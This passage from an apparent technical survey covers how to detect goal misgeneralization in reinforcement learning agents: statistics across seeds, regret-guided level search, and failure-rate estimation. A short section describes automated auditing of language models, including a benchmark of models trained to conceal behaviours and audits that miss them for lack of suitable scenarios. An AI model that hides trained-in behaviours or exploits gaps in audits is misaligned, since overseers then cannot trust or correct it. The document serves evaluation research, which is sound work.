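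The last figure best measures the agent's preference in the levels it can handle, but it leaves out the failures. The first two can make a clumsy agent look better aligned. If the same agent died in 40% of the separating levels, and its other outcomes kept the same proportions, its proxy rate there would fall from 50% to 33% even though its goal hadn't changed. Publishing the raw counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

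Fixing the number of steps instead of the number of episodes can distort the success rate in a way that is harder to notice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated their agents for 512 steps on a batch of 256 levels. A mouse that finds the cheese in 16 steps plays 32 episodes in that time, while one that never finds it plays only four, each lasting the full 128 steps. If a mouse succeeds in half of the levels and fails in the rest, pooling all the episodes gives a success rate of 32 / (32 + 4) = 89%. Averaging within each level first gives the correct 50%.

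### What an average return leaves out

Returns are convenient because the training code already computes them, but very different agents can earn the same return. The table shows two imaginary CoinRun agents on 100 levels where every coin is reachable and none is at the end of the level. The last column gives each agent's average score on a proxy goal, scored as 1 point for reaching the end.

| | Coin | End without coin | Death | Time-out | Average reward | Proxy score |
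|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Agent B | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When they miss the coin, agent A usually runs to the end and agent B usually dies. Average reward does not distinguish them, and neither does regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. A perfect agent would average 10 here if we ignore discounting, so both agents have a regret of 5.

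On a fixed set of levels, return and regret rank agents in the same order, because the best possible average return is the same for every agent. Regret is more useful for comparing results across different sets of levels. If walls cut off the cheese in a maze, the best possible return is zero, so the maze adds no regret but still lowers the average return.

The proxy score separates A from B, but it doesn't show whether an agent reached both targets in the same episode or in different ones. Episode length is informative in a maze where only success can end an episode early, but it can mislead in CoinRun, where agent B's early deaths would shorten its episodes and make it look efficient.

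Discounting can hide differences in success rate as well as in the type of failure. With γ = 0.999, an agent that collects every coin at step 500 has an average return of about 6.1. So does one that collects 64% of the coins at step 50 and misses the rest. Event counts should therefore be the main result, with returns alongside them to show how quickly the agent acted.

### Many episodes are not many agents

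Testing one agent on more episodes can't show what another training seed would have produced. Consider ten agents that differ only in their seed, each tested on 1,000 levels, with these proxy rates:

92%, 88%, 95%, 30%, 90%, 85%, 93%, 20%, 91%, 86%

The mean is 77%. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 10,000) = 0.42 percentage points

and a 95% interval of about 76% to 78%. This interval would be appropriate if the question were how these ten agents behave on similar levels. To find out what the training method tends to produce, the experimenter has to treat each agent as one observation. The standard deviation across the ten agents is 27.7 points, so the standard error of the mean is 27.7 / √10 = 8.8 points. For ten observations, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from about 57% to 97%. It is 24 times as wide as the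 first.

That calculation assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which these agents clearly don't follow. A bootstrap makes weaker assumptions. It draws ten agents at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of those means, which here runs from about 58% to 91%.

Bootstrap intervals can still be too narrow when there are few agents to draw from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) tested them by repeatedly drawing small samples from 200 training runs, and found that they were too narrow with three runs but worked well with ten. Those intervals were for scores combined across many games. The paper warns that the method is less useful for the mean of a single task with few runs, which is the usual situation in a goal misgeneralization experiment. *Empirical Design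 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with one small task, in which several kinds of interval calculated from ten runs missed the true mean. In that example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate estimate of the mean.

Error bars also need a label. Abdel Sadek and colleagues shade one standard error around their averages. Even if the results followed a bell curve, a band of that width would contain the true mean only about 65% of the time with eight seeds and about 58% with three. A 95% interval would be 2.4 times as wide with eight seeds and 4.3 times as wide with three.

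Testing the ten agents above on more episodes would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from differences between agents. Even with 100 episodes per agent instead of 1,000, the standard error would stay at about 8.8 points. Training 40 agents and testing each on 100 episodes would halve the standard error, using 4,000 test episodes in total instead of 10,000. The extra agents take more time to train, which is a good reason to use an environment where a training run takes minutes.

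The most interesting feature of these results is that eight agents mostly pursued the proxy and two mostly didn't, which no interval around the mean shows. Some summaries remove this split altogether, such as the interquartile mean, a popular way to reduce the influence of outliers. It averages only the middle half of the runs and would be 89% here. In most reinforcement learning research an unusual run is a nuisance, but here it shows that the same training can produce a different goal, so the experimenter should plot every agent.

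Small samples can also miss rare goals. If none of ten agents shows some behaviour, the true share could still be as high as 26%. Among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents, only one capable agent preferred the white gem. If that is the true rate, an experimenter would need to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent.

### How low a reward has to be

Since Langosco and colleagues' definition leaves open what counts as a low reward, the experimenter has to choose a standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reviews the reference values that researchers use to judge performance. An agent that gets the coin in 59% of levels looks different against each of them:

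| Reference value | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|
| The best possible return | Poor, because it misses four coins in ten |
| The worst possible return | Good, because the worst possible is zero |
| Doing nothing | Good, because an agent that stands still gets almost no coins |
| Acting at random | Depends on how many coins random movement collects |

The random policy is an especially unstable standard. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, it nearly always reaches one of the two objects, so it would reach the intended one almost half the time if both were equally easy to reach. In a large maze, it might hardly ever reach either.

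The paper proposes two other reference values. The baseline value, V₀, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V₁, is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, such as a world that changes at random. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀

In the paper's grid-world example, people have already moved the world close to a desirable state and continue to improve it, so the baseline is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has undone half the benefit, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

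This standard does not apply to CoinRun. The baseline without an agent is zero because nobody collects any coins, and the agent can't score lower because there are no negative rewards. The standard fits the sphere-visiting agent slightly better, since that agent scores lower by following a misleading partner than by standing still.

For most of these testbeds, a more practical standard would compare the agent with two measured returns. The lower one is its own return when the target is invisible, and the upper one is the return of agents that trained on the test levels' distribution:

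score = (return − invisible-target return) / (return after training on the test distribution − invisible-target return)

If these two returns are 5.5 and 9.5 in CoinRun, an agent with an average reward of 5.9 scores (5.9 − 5.5) / (9.5 − 5.5) = 0.1. This is the one-target correction with a realistic maximum instead of a perfect one. The experimenter could decide beforehand to call the reward low if the upper end of the score's interval across seeds is below 0.5.

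The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and an agent just below it differs little from one just above, but a fixed threshold prevents the experimenter from adjusting the standard to fit the result. The score measures how far the agent falls short of the intended goal, not how much harm it does. A CoinRun agent that scores 0.1 has failed at its task but left its designers no worse off than if they had never run it.

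## Searching automatically for situations that reveal a proxy goal

A hand-built test can only detect a proxy its designer thought of. Moving the coin in CoinRun exposes an agent that runs to the end of the level, but an agent that goes to anything round and yellow would pass this test. An automatic search tries many levels and keeps those in which the agent does badly, so it can find failures that nobody predicted. Researchers still have to decide which levels the search can try and how to score them.

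### Trying every value of one feature

The simplest search is a sweep, which tests every value of one feature while holding the rest fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues swept 122 cheese positions in a maze, running each agent for 512 steps per position and colouring a map of the maze by average return. Agents generally coped with more positions if they had trained on more distinguishing levels or with a more advanced method. The maps show only one training seed per setup, so another agent from the same setup might fail at different positions.

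A sweep is exhaustive only for the features it varies. Varying the mouse's starting point as well would take 123 × 122 = 15,006 levels, which is feasible. But the grid's 169 cells allow 2¹⁶⁹ arrangements of walls, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰, which is too many to test. A sweep of positions also wouldn't reveal a proxy that depends on colour.

### Searching by regret

When there are too many levels to try them all, a search needs a score to guide it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in a level. A corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so a search for high regret should find levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, even if nobody has identified the proxy beforehand.

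They tested two algorithms that alternate between searching for levels and training the agent on them. Prioritized level replay (PLR) works as follows:

1. Draw new levels from the training distribution and let the current agent play them without learning.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level.
3. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer, which holds 4,096.
4. In about one cycle out of three, draw levels from the buffer instead, train the agent on them and update their estimates.

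As the agent masters a level, its regret on that level falls and other levels replace it. The second algorithm, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each round of training, it copies the levels it has just used, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the copies with high regret.

Searching for low return would not work as well, because return is lowest in unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, levels with unreachable cheese filled about 80% of the buffer for most training distributions, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Searching for high regret avoids this problem, because unsolvable levels have zero regret.

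Regret is harder to measure than return, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The researchers compared two estimators:

max-latest = highest return the agent has ever earned in the level − its current average return

oracle-latest = best possible return in the level − its current average return

The oracle version requires solving each level exactly, which is practical in a small grid world but rarely elsewhere. The max-latest version needs only the agent's own record, but it can miss the clearest failures. Suppose the best possible return in a maze is 0.98 and the mouse has never reached the cheese. The oracle estimate is 0.98, but the max-latest estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, so the search discards the level. If the mouse reaches the cheese once by accident, the max-latest estimate rises to nearly the true value. This estimator therefore works best when the agent sometimes succeeds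 by accident and worst when it never deviates from its proxy.

### A guarantee and its conditions

Theorem 1 showed that a good average return in training doesn't rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for training on the worst levels instead. It concerns minimax expected regret, an objective under which the agent tries to minimize its regret in whichever levels are worst for it. If a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, it also comes within ε of the best intended return under any test distribution drawn from the same set of levels. The proof is short:

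test regret ≤ worst-case regret ≤ lowest achievable worst-case regret + ε = 0 + ε

The agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the lowest achievable value is zero. With ε = 0.02, a mouse could lose at most 0.02 in any maze, however rare that maze was in training.

Real training can fall short of this guarantee in several ways:

- The search may not find the worst levels. If it falls up to η short of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η, and a search that never meets a distinguishing level could have an η close to 1.
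- The set of levels may not include the situation that matters. A search that only moves cheese and walls offers no protection against a proxy based on the cheese's colour.
- The reward may be wrong in the unusual levels that the search finds, and the agent would then learn the wrong goal from them.
- The agent may not see the whole level. No policy can then be optimal everywhere, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the test distribution.

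### What the search fixed and where it failed

In nearly every setup, the search chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training distribution, which was usually enough to change what the agent learned. In the corner maze, domain randomization misgeneralized until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, but every regret-guided method produced the intended behaviour at 1%, and some did at lower rates.

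ACCEL with the oracle estimator worked in all three grid worlds at every positive leakage rate tested, down to 0.001%. The published settings imply that an ACCEL run in the corner maze draws roughly 1.6 million new levels, of which about 16 are distinguishing at that lowest rate. PLR draws about twice as many new levels but can only replay them, while ACCEL can fill its buffer with edited copies. PLR with the max-latest estimator was the least robust of the regret-guided methods overall.

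The extra search roughly doubled the running time, from 40 to 80 minutes in the two cheese mazes. But in the cheese-on-a-dish maze at the lowest leakage rates, most regret-guided methods prevented misgeneralization better after 200 million training steps than domain randomization did after 1.5 billion.

If the leakage rate is exactly zero, PLR has no distinguishing levels to find. Whether ACCEL can find any depends on its edits:

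| Edits in the corner maze | Result |
|---|---|
| Change walls and the mouse's start, but never the cheese | Multiplies distinguishing levels, but can't create the first one |
| Also redraw the cheese's position, at random with probability α and otherwise in the corner | Less robust, because most edited copies put the cheese back in the corner |
| Also move the cheese to a random cell every time | Prevents misgeneralization even at α = 0 |

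In the last result, the edits added levels that were missing from the training distribution, and the reward function then determined what the agent should do in them. The result therefore doesn't show that regret alone can resolve an ambiguous training set. Anyone who has to choose which edits to allow is again deciding which features might matter.

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. An agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance in a level with ten keys and only three chests, so the estimator underestimated the best possible return and therefore the regret. As a result, the search failed to favour distinguishing levels, and ACCEL's greater freedom probably made this worse. ACCEL succeeded with the oracle estimator.

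### Searching around a frozen agent

PLR and ACCEL train the agent as they search for levels, so they are possible remedies for goal misgeneralization. To find out what an agent has already learned, the experimenter has to stop training it and then search for levels in which it fails. Low regret on the levels in the buffer is weak evidence that retraining has fixed an agent's goal, because the agent practised on those levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents on new levels from a fixed generator.

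*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of frozen agents. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The researchers trained a network to predict falls from the starting pose, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. They tested the final agent on the poses that the network rated most dangerous. This method typically needed 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a fall, and 198 times fewer to find a failure in an agent that drove a simulated car.

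Another method was to replay the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This sometimes found no failures, because an agent can learn to handle those cases and still fail in others.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same way as its earlier versions. This is plausible when the failure is falling over, but less plausible when it is pursuing the wrong goal. An untrained CoinRun agent mostly dies or gets stuck, and only a skilled one runs past the coin to the end of the level. A predictor trained on early failures would therefore direct the search towards levels with chasms.

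A search for the single worst level can also return many versions of one failure. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, avoided this by keeping an archive with a separate slot for each kind of situation. They studied TiZero, a team of football-playing agents that had trained for 45 days. They divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and compared TiZero with 51 reference policies (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots). The archive had one slot for each combination of cell and reference policy. The search repeatedly took a level from the archive, shifted the players and the ball slightly, and kept the new level if it had higher regret than the one already in its slot.

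Nobody can calculate perfect play in football, so the researchers estimated regret from how much better a reference policy did than TiZero in the same situation. The true regret is at least this large, apart from sampling error. The same approach would suit CoinRun, where an agent trained with coins in random places could serve as the reference. It would also avoid the weakness of the max-latest estimator, because the reference can succeed where the agent under test never has.

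The search found that TiZero passed to offside players, shot from poor angles and sometimes scored own goals without pressure from opponents. The study did not try to attribute these errors in play to a proxy goal. An agent would score own goals if it had learned to shoot at the nearest goal, but also if it had lost track of which way it was facing.

### A score that separates a proxy goal from incompetence

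High regret alone can't distinguish a mouse that goes to the corner from one that gets stuck behind a wall. If the experimenter has a candidate proxy, the search can look for levels with a low intended return and a high proxy return. One way to combine them is

score = (best intended return − agent's intended return) × agent's proxy return

Suppose the cheese and the corner are each 20 steps from the mouse, in opposite directions, and each is worth 1 point under its own goal:

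| What the mouse does | Intended regret | Proxy return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner and stays there | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gets stuck | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits the corner, then fetches the cheese | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Goes to the corner when walls cut off the cheese | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

If the score were instead the intended regret minus the proxy regret, a stuck mouse would get a high score whenever walls cut off the corner, because the proxy regret would be zero.

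A search for high-scoring levels will also find some that scored high by chance. If an agent wanders through the corner and misses the cheese in 5% of episodes in every level, a search that plays one episode in each of 4,096 levels will find about 205 that look like clear cases of corner-seeking. Playing four episodes per level would almost eliminate such cases, since the chance of this happening in all four is about 1 in 160,000. The experimenter should retest the highest-scoring levels with new episodes and report only the results of the retest.

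The main drawback of this score is that it requires a candidate proxy, which the search was meant to make unnecessary. A two-stage search reduces this problem. The experimenter first searches by regret, using an archive to keep the failures varied, and looks for a pattern in what the agent does. If the agent often ends up beside a wall, "go to the wall" becomes a candidate, and a second search on new levels can test that proxy.

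### Choosing levels that tell rewards apart

Once there are several candidate goals, the most useful level is the one where they call for the most different behaviour. Research on inverse reinforcement learning supports this approach. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can freely change the effects of actions can recover an agent's reward as fully as theory allows, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to optimal.

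Larian and colleagues used a similar step-by-step method to teach a reward to a learner. At each step, their algorithm picks the environment that rules out the largest number of remaining wrong rewards. In grid worlds, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in layouts the teacher had not used, while the same amount of feedback spread at random left substantial regret.

The four candidate goals for the CoinRun agent are getting the coin, moving right, going where the coin used to be, and going to the wall. Moving the coin separates the first goal from the other three, and then making the wall permeable separates moving right from the last two. Separating those two clearly requires another change, such as a longer level in which the wall is further away than the coin ever was.

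The candidate can also be a reward that a person has written. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method by He and Dragan in which the learner looks for an unusual environment where the written reward fails, so the person can correct the reward.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies how short a test of an agent's values can be. It counts an agent as aligned if every policy that is optimal for the agent's reward is also optimal for the human's. This is the same one-way condition that defines a non-distinguishing level. The paper proves that two specially built environments can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments, but the proof assumes that the agent acts perfectly on its reward and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A trained maze agent makes mistakes, and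 nobody knows which features it uses, so two levels would not be enough to determine its goal.

### Automated audits of language models

For language models, the equivalent of a level is a conversation or a task, and another language model can do the searching. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes two such tools. In Petri, an auditor model checks hypotheses a researcher has specified by inventing scenarios, simulating the tools available in them and holding long conversations with the model under test. Bloom examines one kind of behaviour in more depth.

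Such a search is hard to judge on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what it should find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours that it usually does not disclose, and measures how often an automated investigator identifies the behaviour. The most effective tools used another model to generate varied prompts. Petri's default scenarios helped to find some behaviours but not others, partly because they concentrate on opportunities for serious sabotage. An audit can miss a behaviour if its starting scenarios give the model no occasion to show it, just as a search over mazes can miss a proxy goal if it never moves the cheese.

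Testing the search on agents with known goals would be just as useful in a maze. An experimenter could train some agents on the proxy reward, for reaching the corner, and others to reach cheese placed at random, then run the search on both groups. A search that misses corner-seeking in the first group is too weak, and one that reports it in the second has too many false alarms.

### What a found failure says about frequency

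One reproducible failure proves that the agent can fail, but the share of failures among the levels a search returns doesn't measure how often the agent will fail. A nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the levels that Samvelyan and colleagues found, but on random levels TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average.

If the experimenter knows how much more often the search picks each kind of level than the test distribution does, importance weights can correct for it. Uesato and colleagues used this method to estimate failure rates. Each failure counts in proportion to

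weight = probability of the level in the test distribution / probability that the search picks it

Suppose the cheese is behind the mouse's starting point in 2% of test levels, but the search picks such levels half of the time. Their weight is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and the weight of the others is 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. In 1,000 episodes, the mouse fails in 300 of the 500 levels with the cheese behind it and in 5 of the other 500. The raw failure rate is 30.5%, but the corrected rate is

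(300 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96) / 1,000 ≈ 2.2%

The correction requires the search to have some chance of picking every level in which the agent might fail. It doesn't work for an archive of the worst levels, because nobody knows the probability that a given level enters it. The corrected rate also applies to only one trained agent and one test distribution.

Published examples are a poor guide to how often training produces a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of theirs to show goal misgeneralization. They later described from memory how much work each one had taken. The misleading partner and InstructGPT's advice on stealing needed no adjustment, and the test with unknowns in sums worked immediately. Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment, partly because the agent at first did not learn to plan its routes well. Tree Gridworld began as a version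 of Monster Gridworld without episodes, but the agent usually failed even to learn to collect shields, so the researchers removed the shields.

Many other ideas never reached the paper. In one, the researchers suspected that a language model accustomed to summarizing news would treat stating facts as a goal and invent some when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed odd rather than competently directed at a goal. Readers who see only the successful examples can't tell how many designs were tried, so experimenters should also report the ones that failed.

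For a more systematic search, Shah and colleagues propose estimating what share of the features that stayed fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they vary in the test. In CoinRun, these features include the coin's position, the direction of travel and the wall at the end. An experimenter could list as many as possible before training, choose some at random, change them one at a time and score each result by the same rules. If 3 out of 20 randomly chosen features caused misgeneralization, the estimate would be 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%.

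The estimate would depend on how the features are listed. Counting every possible coin position as a separate feature would give a different percentage from counting position once. The list is also much harder to write for a system that works in the outside world. Shah and colleagues' examples of fixed features there include cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war.
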